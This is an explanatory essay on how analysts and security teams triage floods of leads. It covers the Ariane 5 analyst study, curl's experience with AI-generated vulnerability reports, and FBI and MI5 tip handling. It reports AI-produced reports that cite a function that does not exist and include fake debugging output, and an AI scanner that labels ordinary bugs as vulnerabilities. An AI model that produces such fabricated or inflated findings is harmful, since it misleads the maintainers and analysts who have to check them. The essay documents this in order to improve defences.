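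Other mistakes came from articles that were wrong. The guidance system had shut down and sent no steering data, but Analysts 6 and 7 both read an article claiming that it had reset itself in flight and sent bad steering data. Both also read an article with the correct account. Analyst 6 opened this one last, while trying to find out why tests hadn't caught the fault. He or she gave no sign of noticing that the two articles disagreed, and the wrong version went into the briefing.

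Analyst 7 noticed that the wrong account conflicted with a third article. He preferred the third because it was later, came from a more authoritative source and wasn't a translation. He was right, but he remarked that the wrong account "sounds good". Its author wrote as if he understood the engineering. Patterson and colleagues think Analyst 7 would probably have believed it if he had read nothing else, even though he specialised in launch vehicles and already knew that the failure involved guidance software. He also didn't notice that an article he had opened earlier supported his choice.

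The last source of error was information that had gone out of date. On 5 June 1996, a scientist on the Cluster project said that it was over. A month later, reports said that engineers might rebuild one satellite, and seven months after the accident, the plan was to rebuild all four. Analyst 6 opened two articles that touched on the subject, both published before the reports of rebuilding, and reported that the programme had ended. The same analyst put the delay to the next Ariane 5 launch at about six months, when it was actually almost 17.

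Outdated reports are the hardest of these problems to fix. Checking a claim against a second independent source should catch most bad assumptions and inaccurate articles, but it can miss outdated reports, because two honest, well-informed people could both have said in June 1996 that Cluster was finished. Few of the analysts looked for updates, and some made them harder to find by adding "1996" to their searches. Between 14% and 27% of the articles on those analysts' final lists were from after 1996, compared with 33% to 44% for four of the other analysts.

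Nearly all of the analysts made mistakes. They forgot where a fact had come from or how many articles supported it, or they counted two descriptions from one source as confirmation. The software made this worse by showing only one article at a time. The analysts knew how to guard against most of these mistakes. They described printing out reports and highlighting each theme so that they could see which sources agreed. During the exercise they mostly skipped this or did a much shorter version, and they said they did the same at work when they were busy.

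### Judging other people's explanations

Patterson and colleagues found that analysts mainly had to decide which author to believe. The analysts almost never worked from bare observations. They read articles whose authors had already chosen an explanation and fitted the facts into it, material the researchers call "second-order" data. The researchers had expected the task to resemble medical diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the symptoms, thinks of illnesses that could cause them and picks the one that fits best, and they were surprised to see little of this.

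The analysts judged each text by clues in it and by what they knew about its source. This skill didn't depend on knowing about rockets, and the researchers doubted that a novice would have it.

An AI-generated lead is also usually second-order data. A tip that a warehouse holds stolen explosives may rest on a photograph, a neighbour's complaint or nothing at all, and the model has already turned whatever it had into a story. If the model summarised a news article, the analyst is reading the model's interpretation of a journalist's interpretation.

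AI also weakens each of the clues that helped Analyst 7. He distrusted a translation, but a model can turn a foreign article into clean English with no sign that it was translated. He preferred the later article, but the date on an AI-generated lead may only be when the model wrote it, which could be months after the events were observed. He relied on the authority of the source, but a tip from a stranger's chatbot has none. The technical fluency of the text would remain as a clue, but it nearly misled him.

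The study included no AI-generated text, so this comparison is an inference. It suggests that analysts should try to trace a lead back to the original observation, such as a photograph or the page that an agent opened, because otherwise they are only choosing between competing accounts.

### Three diagnoses of data overload

People who try to fix data overload often disagree about what is wrong. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998), an earlier report by the same research team, describes three diagnoses and the remedy each one implies.

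The first explanation is that the screen is too cluttered, so designers should remove some items or move less important ones to a second screen. In the early 1980s, designers proposed limits on how much of a display could be lit. Woods and colleagues reject this remedy because the importance of an item can change. Laurent Kabila was a minor opposition figure in Zaire until he emerged as the rebel leader in the 1997 civil war. Old reports about his ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda then became important, and a filter that kept only reports about important people would have hidden them.

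The second diagnosis is a workload bottleneck, in which people have more to read than they have time for. One analyst had 24 hours to report everything known about command structures in Somalia. His search returned 42,000 documents, and he estimated he could scan 15,000 messages a day. The usual remedy is software that does some of the work, such as ranking reports or alerting the analyst to new ones.

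Woods and colleagues accept that this diagnosis fits intelligence work, but they doubt that software alone can solve the problem. A program also has to work out what matters. In the 1980s, engineers built systems to diagnose faults in industrial equipment, but the systems investigated every change in the sensor readings until they stalled. The engineers had to add another layer of software to pick out the changes worth investigating. Users also have to supervise the program, often when they are busiest.

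This objection was stronger in 1998 than it is now. The report considered keyword searches and rule-based programs, and a modern language model can take far more context into account. But it still can't predict which minor politician will lead a rebellion next year.

Woods and colleagues prefer the third diagnosis, that people struggle to see what an item means when they can't know in advance which items will be informative. During the war in Zaire, many reports described a town falling to the rebels, but the significance depended on the town. The fall of Lubutu meant that the rebels were pursuing refugees from a rival ethnic group, at Lubumbashi control of minerals was at stake, and the fall of Kasindi showed that Ugandan forces had crossed the border. They suggest organising reports around a model of the subject, such as relations between ethnic groups in the region, so that an analyst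 can see how each report fits with the others and what departs from the expected pattern.

The paper acknowledges that the model may be wrong. Israeli intelligence had a clear model in 1973, and software that organized that autumn's reports around it would have made most of them look reassuring.

The Ariane results partly support the third diagnosis, because Analysts 6 and 8 had short enough lists and plenty of time left but didn't recognise the articles they needed. But the volume of documents was also a constraint, since no display would have let one person read the 42,000 documents on Somalia in a day.

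Woods and colleagues also argue that software should highlight promising items and keep the rest available, so that the analyst can recover from the software's mistakes. This is safer than deleting the rest, but the effect can be much the same when there are too many leads to check. If the hypothetical team can check 216 leads a day, it will probably never read a real lead ranked 900th.

*Aiding the Intelligence Analyst* (Patterson, Woods and colleagues, 2001) later developed nine design ideas from the Ariane findings, including a tool for finding updates and a way to track which reports agreed or conflicted. It presented them as animated mock-ups, which are useful for discussing a design but can't show that it would reduce mistakes.

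### More information and more confidence

The slower Ariane analysts read more and made fewer mistakes, but reading more doesn't always help. In 1973, the psychologist Paul Slovic showed eight experienced horse-race handicappers a list of 88 facts that a racing chart might give about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and its jockey's record. Each handicapper chose the five facts he would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. Slovic gave them data from 40 past races, with nothing to identify the horses, and asked them to predict the top five finishers. They predicted each race four times, with more facts each time, and said how confident they were.

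On average, the handicappers were no more accurate with 40 facts than with five. Two improved, three got worse and three stayed the same, yet all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence had matched their accuracy quite well with five facts, but they were overconfident by the time they had 40.

In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case history in four parts and asked them the same 25 questions about the patient after each part. Between the first part and the last, their accuracy rose from about 26% to 28%, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in 2008, in three studies where people judged the outcomes of American football games.

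The handicappers' result can be reconciled with the Ariane study because the two groups started with different information. Slovic's handicappers got the facts they valued most at the start, and everything they received was true. The Ariane analysts still had to find the key reports, so each extra article gave them another chance to find one of the best nine or to discover that something they had already read was wrong. Reading more probably helps while an analyst is still looking for the key reports, and helps less once they have them.

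The kind of information matters too. Forty facts about a horse's past form may add little to the best five, but a report that the horse went lame this morning should change the prediction. Similarly, one new fact that contradicts a lead can be more useful than a page of supporting detail.

The supporting details in an AI-generated lead will usually be consistent with each other, because they all come from the same text. An analyst who reads 40 consistent details about an alleged plot may feel much surer than one who reads five, although neither has checked anything.

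Experts may not know what convinced them, either. In 1972, Slovic and two colleagues asked stock-market analysts to rate the prospects of 50 securities and then to say how much weight they had given to factors such as earnings growth. The researchers compared these answers with the weights that best fitted the actual ratings. In this study and others like it, a simple statistical model described the experts' decisions better than their own explanations did, and a few factors usually explained most of the decisions. An analyst who tells a manager why they dropped a lead may therefore be honestly mistaken.

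### Rare targets

The invented team's calculation assumed that checks are always right. Visual search experiments suggest that people make more mistakes when the target is rare.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one.

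Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared in a simple search if volunteers could correct their last answer. In harder searches that looked more like luggage screening, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that many of the misses remained even with that option.

The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where real cancers are rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a separate session, where half the cases were positive, they missed 12%.

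Most leads are text, for which there is less evidence. In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people process 300 e-mails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. An attack was most likely to succeed when only 1% of messages were attacks.

If analysts missed real leads at the rates in the 2005 experiment, filtering would also help them recognise more of the real leads they see, a benefit the earlier table left out. With the 5% filter, about one in seven of the leads that reach an analyst is real. At a miss rate of 16%, analysts would recognise about 15 of the 18 real ones. If real leads were as rare as they are in the unfiltered queue, the miss rate would be 30% and analysts would recognise about 13. The true rates for leads could be quite different, since a 20-minute check gives an analyst far more time to think than a glance at an image. Skimming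 2,000 titles a day is much closer to the conditions of the experiment.

Rarity can also lead people to identify too many targets rather than too few. David Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that as blue dots became less common, volunteers began to call some purple dots blue. Volunteers also broadened their judgments of which faces were threatening and which research proposals were unethical as those became rarer. Feedback seems to explain at least part of the difference. In a 2021 study, Wanyi Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed more rare targets when they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, they became more willing to call something a target.

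A triage team could therefore become too strict or too lenient. Analysts who keep hearing that their leads came to nothing may start to dismiss real ones. Those who get no feedback, as often happened with the NSA's telephone leads, may gradually start forwarding weaker leads.

### Experiments that varied the number of reports

The Ariane study shows how skilled people work when they have far more to read than they can manage. But all the analysts searched the same database, so the study can't show whether they would have done better with 200 articles than with 2,000. Since 2001, experiments with intelligence analysts have mostly compared methods or software. No public experiment seems to have randomly assigned working analysts different numbers of reports and then scored their answers, though intelligence agencies may have run some in secret.

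Computer security analysts face a similar problem. In a 2023 experiment, Lucas Layman and William Roden asked volunteers to decide whether simulated alarms from a network monitor were real. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86%. The second group was 40% slower, and a much smaller share of the alarms they marked as real were real. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because fewer of their alarms were real to begin with. The researchers found no significant difference in the share of real attacks that the two groups caught, which is some evidence against the idea that false alarms always make people miss real ones. But they varied the proportion of false alarms rather than the number of alarms, and their volunteers did one short exercise, while a security analyst may face many false alarms every day for years.

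The Ariane analysts also used tools that are now out of date. They could search by keyword but not by meaning, and they had no software to summarise 400 articles or detect that two of them disagreed. Modern tools could have shown Analyst 9 several of the best nine articles, all of which his search missed. They might also have led him to stop even sooner.

An agency could fill this gap with its own closed cases. It would give every analyst the same question and the same few decisive reports, add 200 other reports for half of them and 2,000 for the rest, and require everyone to work for the same length of time. The equal time matters because the Ariane analysts who read least also stopped first, so their results don't separate the effect of having too much to read from the effect of stopping too soon.

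## Deciding what enters the queue

In those experiments, the researchers decided how many reports each person received. A working team can partly control this number by setting rules about who may send a lead and what it must contain. Many teams used to manage with loose rules because a credible report took so long to prepare that few people wrote one unless they thought they had found something.

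### Effort as a filter

Take someone who sends reports in the hope of a reward. A report is worth sending if

$$p \times R > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the team accepts it, *R* is the reward and *c* is the cost of preparing it. Suppose the reward is $500 and a report takes five hours, which the sender values at $20 each. The cost is $100, so the report is worth sending only if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. If a chatbot can produce the same report for $1, a 0.2% chance is enough. The team that has to check it saves nothing.

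The reward can also be credit or a line on a CV. *p* is the sender's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot to find a flaw and believes the answer will think the report is almost certainly right, and may send it even for no reward.

Effort was always an imprecise filter. It let through people who put in a little work and hoped to get lucky, and it kept out people who had found something real but wrote poor English or had no time. Chatbots also help the people it kept out, so a team that tries to restore the old barrier will lose some good leads.

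### curl, 2019 to 2026

The best-documented case is curl, free software that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has published figures on its security reports for years. In *The pressure*, he puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Outsiders report suspected vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, and a small team checks them. The team grades each confirmed vulnerability by severity and treats anything below "low" as an ordinary bug, as Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

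From April 2019, curl paid for confirmed vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for many organisations. By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports. The team confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and another 77 as ordinary bugs. The remaining two-thirds were neither, but Stenberg wrote that most of the rubbish had been quick to recognise.

A report from 28 December 2023 took Stenberg longer. Written in good English, it wrongly claimed that curl could write past the end of a block of memory, and it proposed a fix. The sender had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. Stenberg spent nineteen minutes reading the code three times without finding the flaw, then asked the sender questions and closed the report that afternoon. He concluded that better-written junk is worse because it takes longer to rule out.

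By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports to curl had turned out to be vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). About 20% were obvious "AI slop", or careless machine-written text. Many of the others may also have come from chatbots, but Stenberg couldn't tell. Each report took three or four of the team's seven members between half an hour and three hours each, or roughly 1.5 to 12 hours in all. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

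One May 2025 report about curl described an attack using HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, and included output from a debugging tool. The function named as the cause didn't exist in curl, and the output was fake, according to a talk by Stenberg recounted in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, wrote that the project had received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January, after confirming 87 vulnerabilities and paying out more than $100,000. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code.

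curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, without restoring the rewards, after Stenberg (2026) announced the change on 25 February in *curl security moves again*. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* originally omitted the return, then added a correction dating it to February, while Stenberg's later posts say March.

In April, after the return, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day.

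| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415, or fewer than two a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | No figure published |

These are a busy maintainer's estimates, and they are only roughly consistent. If one report a day was double the 2025 rate, then 2025 must have averaged at least three and a half reports a week, so the second half of the year was far busier than the first.

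There is little evidence that ending rewards improved the reports. On 4 February, Stenberg said early data suggested that ending them might make little difference. Three weeks later he said that the flood had largely dried up, though he wondered whether the move to GitHub had confused people. When a reader asked what the project had done to improve quality, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In fact, curl had dropped its rewards a few weeks earlier. But in an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him that they were seeing the same trend. People with the problem were more likely to answer, but better tools still explain a change across many projects more easily than one project's decision to end rewards does.

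Rewards can't fully explain the 2025 surge in reports either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports those projects received had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

### Too many true reports

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get access at first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it. He then accepted an offer to have someone else scan curl with the model, and received the results on 6 May.

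The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, the curl team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

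His conclusion was reasonable for that scan, but the scan was a hard test for the model. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software, and found a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. An attacker would need an unlikely combination of conditions, but the curl team still rated the flaw "high", a grade it had given only twice since 2021, and brought forward its next release (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the scanner uses, so the finding isn't direct evidence about Mythos, but it weakens the case for dismissing such tools.

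The scanner also sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single e-mail on 5 November. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg acknowledges in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that these were good reports that labelled bugs as vulnerabilities too readily. The batch's precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting anything worth fixing. A team can't judge whether its leads are good until it has agreed which of these to count.

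Earlier in 2026, roughly 15% of all reports described vulnerabilities and about 43% described ordinary bugs. So nearly 60% contained something real, up from 34% in the January 2024 figures. The team still had to read the other 40% or so, which described neither. Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

By mid-November, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 87 in the nearly seven years when it paid for them. Each one takes more work than a false report because, after checking it, someone has to write a fix, work out which versions have the flaw, and publish a notice for users. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

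Better AI had replaced the problem of false leads with one of too many true leads, and Microsoft may be going through something similar. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026), by the founder of HackerOne's competitor Bugcrowd, reports figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions rose tenfold to about 10,000 a month, while the share with "nothing to fix" fell from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist, so those 2,400 reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 15 engineers. The company also has to deal with the other 7,600 reports.

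Many true reports are also duplicates. On 17 May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in *Linux 7.1-rc4* (2026) that AI reports had made the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He wrote that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, so the list's members spent their time forwarding messages or explaining that a bug had been fixed weeks earlier. The project's new guidance, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), adds that most of the reports described ordinary bugs. According to Slashdot, several people often reported the same bug on the same day.

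Torvalds responded by handling AI-found bugs in public. If one person can find a flaw with a widely available tool, so can others, and keeping it on a private list protects very little. A public list also lets senders see whether someone has already reported a bug. Curl adopted a similar rule from 26 October for flaws of low and medium severity, but it still takes reports of serious flaws in private because attackers can read a public list too. Few intelligence or police teams could make their leads public, because the leads name people and reveal sources. These teams have to find duplicates themselves, and they shouldn't treat repeated copies of a lead as independent confirmation.

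### Intake rules and what they achieved

Software projects have tried most of the obvious ways to control what enters their queues. None ran a controlled trial, so the results below are the participants' own observations.

| Rule | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senders must disclose AI use | At curl, it worked for three or four reports | Senders can lie, and honest ones use AI too |
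| Bans and public shaming | At curl, shaming helped somewhat and bans did little | A banned sender can open a new account |
| No rewards | curl's reports fell in February 2026, then rose above their old level | Some senders want credit, or sincerely believe the chatbot |
| Reputation scores | HackerOne's scores didn't stop the flood at curl | Newcomers have no score to lose |
| A working demonstration | GitHub began to require one in May 2026 and has published no results | It may prove a trivial point |
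| A submission fee | curl considered one and decided against it | It also deters honest senders |

Disclosure of AI use was probably the wrong thing to ask for. By October 2026, every report curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, so disclosure would no longer have helped distinguish good reports from bad.

A working demonstration, a script or small program that the team can run to watch the flaw appear, is more useful. GitHub introduced its rule because submissions that showed no real security impact were overwhelming its team, according to Help Net Security. AI tools now write demonstrations easily, but one that works is evidence of a flaw no matter who wrote it, which isn't true of a well-written paragraph. The team does have to run the demonstration itself, since a fake report can include convincing output, as the HTTP/3 one did. A demonstration also can't settle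 whether a flaw matters. The 45 findings from the OSS Scanner came with demonstrations, but only five were vulnerabilities.

Stenberg also asks senders to explain the problem in a short first paragraph that they write themselves. He argues that anyone who can't do this doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. This restores a little of the effort that reporting used to take and means very little extra work for an honest sender, although a dishonest one can have a chatbot write that paragraph too.

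Reputation is a poor filter at curl because most reports come from first-time reporters, often under pseudonyms. If the team put strangers last, it would delay many reports of real vulnerabilities. But treating everyone as a stranger can discourage experienced researchers. Shubham Shah, one such researcher, told Help Net Security that some companies now take far longer to review genuine reports. He said he couldn't see himself continuing to send good work to companies that don't distinguish him from someone with no record. A flood of bad leads can therefore lower the share of good ones both by adding to the total and by driving away people who send good leads.

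Nobody in these cases has tested a fee. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed that senders pay $10 and get $20 back if the report is real. A report would then be worth sending only if it is more likely right than wrong, a far stricter test than the 0.2% in the earlier example. But a sender who trusts the chatbot will pay anyway, at least once. Stenberg objects that international payments and refunds take work and that a fee would put off some people with real findings. A fee would be even worse for police tips, because a frightened witness shouldn't have to pay a deposit.

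Ellis thinks restricting senders is acceptable only to gain time. He argues that a vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it, and that a team that turns the report away still has the vulnerability. He is right about the risk, but less convincing about what a small team should do in the meantime. Seven people, most of them part-time, can't give every plausible report an hour, and if they don't choose which to leave out, the order of arrival will determine it.

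### Senders who cannot be refused

In July 2026, the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its members could rest. As far as Stenberg could tell, one person ignored the notice and e-mailed him directly, and he ignored the e-mail. He later wrote that the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency followed, but that was partly luck. The report of the serious flaw arrived in mid-September, and if the researcher had found the flaw in early July, the report would have waited a month.

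Even curl can't refuse everything, because a sender whose report it rejects can appeal to MITRE, which oversees CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. One sender did so in February 2026 over a bug that curl considered harmless. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with it in June.

Police have much less freedom to turn leads away. The officers who testified about Meta's unusable tips can't ban Meta or stop accepting tips for a month, because any one tip might concern a child in danger.

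Meta can't easily send fewer reports, either. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline once they know about it. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and raised the fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. A large platform now faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. There is no fine for sending a useless report, and platforms can decide how much supporting evidence to include. A cautious company will therefore report anything doubtful, much as the NSA passed on weak phone numbers to avoid being the agency that held one back.

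In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had looked at. Some other appeals courts have taken a different view. Where the ruling applies, investigators can take longer to check a tip if no person reviewed it before it was sent.

Meta's training programme for the authorities may help officers work faster, but it can't supply an image that is missing from a tip. A better remedy would be to agree on the minimum each tip must contain, such as the message or picture that triggered it, the reason for the flag, and whether a person had looked at it. Police could still accept tips without these and put them in a separate queue. Police can't set this standard alone, so it would have to come from Congress, the organisation that runs the CyberTipline, or Meta.

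### Leads that are cheap to test

Software teams can check a lead more easily than most analysts can, because they have the code and can run a demonstration in minutes. Anyone who repeats the test should get the same result, and a failed test doesn't hurt anyone.

There is no comparable way to check a tip that a named man intends to attack a railway station. Detectives could watch him for a month and see nothing, even if he is still planning it. He might also have intended an attack in March but changed his mind by May. Interviewing him could do harm, by frightening him if he is innocent or warning him if he is guilty.

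Most leads fall in between, and an analyst can often test part of the claim. If the tip also says that the man rented a van on Tuesday, a call to the rental company may settle that point. The result is informative only if a liar would probably have got it wrong. A chatbot can fill a false accusation with true details from the man's public posts, so confirming his employer and street provides almost no evidence of his intentions. A detail that only a witness could know is much better evidence. A team can reasonably require a quick test before accepting a lead if one exists. Otherwise, it has to ask how the sender knows, and accept that many true leads will come without a good answer.

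This also limits how far curl's experience applies to other fields. Reports to curl probably improved in part because an AI tool can run the software and discard a claim that fails before anybody sends it. An AI tool can't test a tip about a stranger's plans this way. Better models might give analysts many mostly true leads about things a model can look up or measure, such as ship movements or company records, while making leads about intentions more persuasive without making them more accurate.

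### Deliberate flooding

The people who flooded curl with reports wanted money or credit, or thought they were helping, and none of them seems to have meant to paralyse the project. But someone who did want to overwhelm a team could use much the same method to hide a real lead among false ones, exhaust the analysts, or provoke the team into closing a channel that honest people use.

An attacker might spend only a few dollars producing 1,000 false leads, but the invented team would lose more than four and a half working days if it checked them.

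Defenders can depend heavily on repetition to recognize false threats. On 13 December 2018, schools, businesses and newspapers across the United States and Canada received e-mails threatening to set off a bomb unless they paid $20,000 in Bitcoin. Some evacuated. The messages were so alike that police forces could compare them and announce within hours that they looked like a hoax. The sender apparently wanted money, but the threats also tied up the police. A language model could have made every message different, and officers would then have needed longer to see that the messages were connected.

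Rules that work on opportunists do little against a hostile sender, who doesn't care about rewards, can afford a small fee, and may build up a good reputation before using it. Limiting how much of the team's time any group of senders can take helps more. For example, the invented team could reserve half of its 216 daily checks for senders with a good record, so that a flood of leads from strangers could never take more than 108. It could also cap the checks it gives to any cluster of leads that arrive together and make similar claims, and store the rest in case one matters later.

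Both measures have drawbacks. On a day without an attack, the reserved checks may go to weaker leads while a stranger with a real warning waits, so a team still needs a way to notice urgent messages from people it doesn't know. An attacker who learns about the cap can spread leads across more accounts and more days. The team should therefore keep the exact limits secret.

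## Deciding which leads to check first

A team that controls what enters its queue still has to decide which lead to check next. The FBI and MI5, the British security service, both have procedures for this, and official reviews have described how each agency's procedures failed before an attack. In both cases, staff already had the important information but mishandled it.

### The FBI's threat intake centre

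Until 2012, FBI field offices took their own calls from the public, which could overwhelm their agents, according to the Associated Press (2018). The FBI then moved call-taking to a single centre in Clarksburg, West Virginia, first called the Public Access Line and now the National Threat Operations Center. In 2017 the centre received about 765,000 calls and 735,000 e-mail tips and had just over 160 staff to handle them, according to *Statement of David Bowdich* (2018), the FBI deputy director's testimony to the Senate. If each of them worked 220 eight-hour shifts a year, they had about 11 minutes for each call or e-mail. By 2024 the centre was receiving about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, slightly more than in 2017, according to The Washington Times (2024).

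A call taker listens to the caller, searches FBI databases for related records and writes a summary. In 2018, staff used judgment to decide whether the source and story were credible enough for the tip to be passed on. A former FBI official who oversaw the West Virginia site told KVUE that this decision could be largely "subjective". Bowdich estimated that one call in ten became a lead for agents, according to WHYY's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress*.

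The FBI records tips that may involve terrorism in Guardian, its threat-tracking database. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Identify Homegrown Violent* (2020), a supervisor reads each entry, along with any preliminary work, and marks it either for an assessment or as "information only". The second label covers entries that lack detail, fall outside federal jurisdiction, repeat something the FBI is already investigating, or give the FBI no proper reason to look into them, such as a complaint about a protest. The FBI keeps these entries so that analysts can search them for patterns.

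An assessment is the FBI's lowest level of inquiry. An agent needs an authorised purpose to start one, but no particular evidence of a threat. Since September 2015, agents have had to run a set of database searches and interview the person being assessed if they know who it is. The field office then opens an investigation or closes the assessment. Headquarters reviews each closed counterterrorism assessment within 15 days and can have the office reopen it. In 2008, FBI policy gave offices 30 days to close a Guardian entry, according to an earlier report by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

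The FBI handles tips about threats to life faster than other tips. The Bureau of Justice Assistance defines such a threat as an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to anyone. Under FBI guidance from January 2019, the intake centre decides whether a tip meets the definition and sends it to a field office. The office must agree that the tip qualifies and take all necessary steps to deal with the threat within 24 hours.

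The FBI has limited ways of knowing whether its agents follow these rules. GAO (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the bureau relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules on assessments. The FBI accepts that this probably undercounts the breaches.

### The January 2018 call

On 25 September 2017, a man in Mississippi e-mailed the FBI about a comment on his YouTube page. Someone with the username Nikolas Cruz had written "Im going to be a professional school shooter". An agent and a local task force officer interviewed the man a week later and got a screenshot of the comment. The agent searched FBI databases and public sources, decided he couldn't identify the commenter, and closed the lead on 11 October. The FBI could have asked YouTube for help, but agents thought federal prosecutors were unlikely to approve the request, according to the House Oversight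 Committee.

On 5 January 2018, a close friend of the Cruz family rang the intake centre and spoke for more than 13 minutes. She said she was worried about Cruz "getting into a school and just shooting the place up", as Pacific Standard reported. She also said he had bought several weapons, threatened his mother with a rifle, mutilated small animals and talked about killing people. She had already contacted the Parkland police.

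The call taker searched the databases and found the closed lead from Mississippi. She consulted her supervisor, and they took no further action. Nobody told the Miami field office or, according to McClatchy (2018), the police in Parkland. On 14 February, Cruz killed 17 people at his former school.

A lack of time doesn't explain this very well. The call taker heard a long and specific account, ran the right search and found the right record. But she didn't ask any of the standard follow-up questions, and neither she nor the supervisor documented their conversation. They later gave differing accounts of it, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2018), so the FBI struggled to establish why they had closed the lead. In the audit, the inspector general says only that staff marked the call as having no value.

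The agent had closed the first lead because he couldn't work out who Nikolas Cruz was. The January caller knew Cruz personally, so she supplied the missing fact. Two people with no apparent connection had now reported the same danger. The closed lead should have made her call more alarming, but it may have made it less so, because people can take a closed record to mean that somebody has already dealt with the problem.

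Before the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, an FBI agent closed an assessment of Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the bombers, after setting up an alert in case he travelled abroad. Tsarnaev later went to Russia. The agent may not have received the alert, but he told the inspector general that he wouldn't have acted on it because he had closed the assessment. FBI supervisors said the trip was significant and warranted further investigation. An analyst who finds a closed lead should read why a colleague closed it and ask whether that reason still holds.

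After Parkland, the FBI doubled the number of special agent supervisors who review tips taken by other staff. It also planned to split calls into two tiers, nuisance calls and possible leads, according to The Ithacan. A supervisory agent would have to review any possible lead containing a word on a "key threat word list". This rule would almost certainly have caught the January call. However, a chatbot asked for an alarming tip will probably include several of the listed words, and a frightened relative who avoids mentioning the threat directly may use none.

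The inspector general also found a problem that more supervisors may not solve. In 2016, an internal FBI review reported "investigative desensitization" in field offices, caused by the many terrorism tips that were hoaxes, malicious or unfounded accusations, or reports about people with mental health problems. This resembles the effect of rare targets in the visual search experiments, although the FBI didn't measure how many real threats its agents missed as a result.

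### MI5 and Salman Abedi

Most public knowledge of MI5's procedures comes from reviews after attacks. According to these reviews, officers consider four things when a lead arrives: how serious the risk is, how credible the information is, whether MI5 can act on it, and whether an investigation would be proportionate. If the lead passes, officers investigate, and the person it concerns becomes a "subject of interest". MI5 ranks its investigations by priority, with credible attack plans at the top and uncorroborated reports well below them.

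MI5 investigators can close a subject of interest they no longer consider a threat, but the agency keeps the record. In 2017 it had about 3,000 active subjects of interest and more than 20,000 closed ones. MI5 doesn't appear to have published deadlines for these steps or the rank an officer needs to close a lead.

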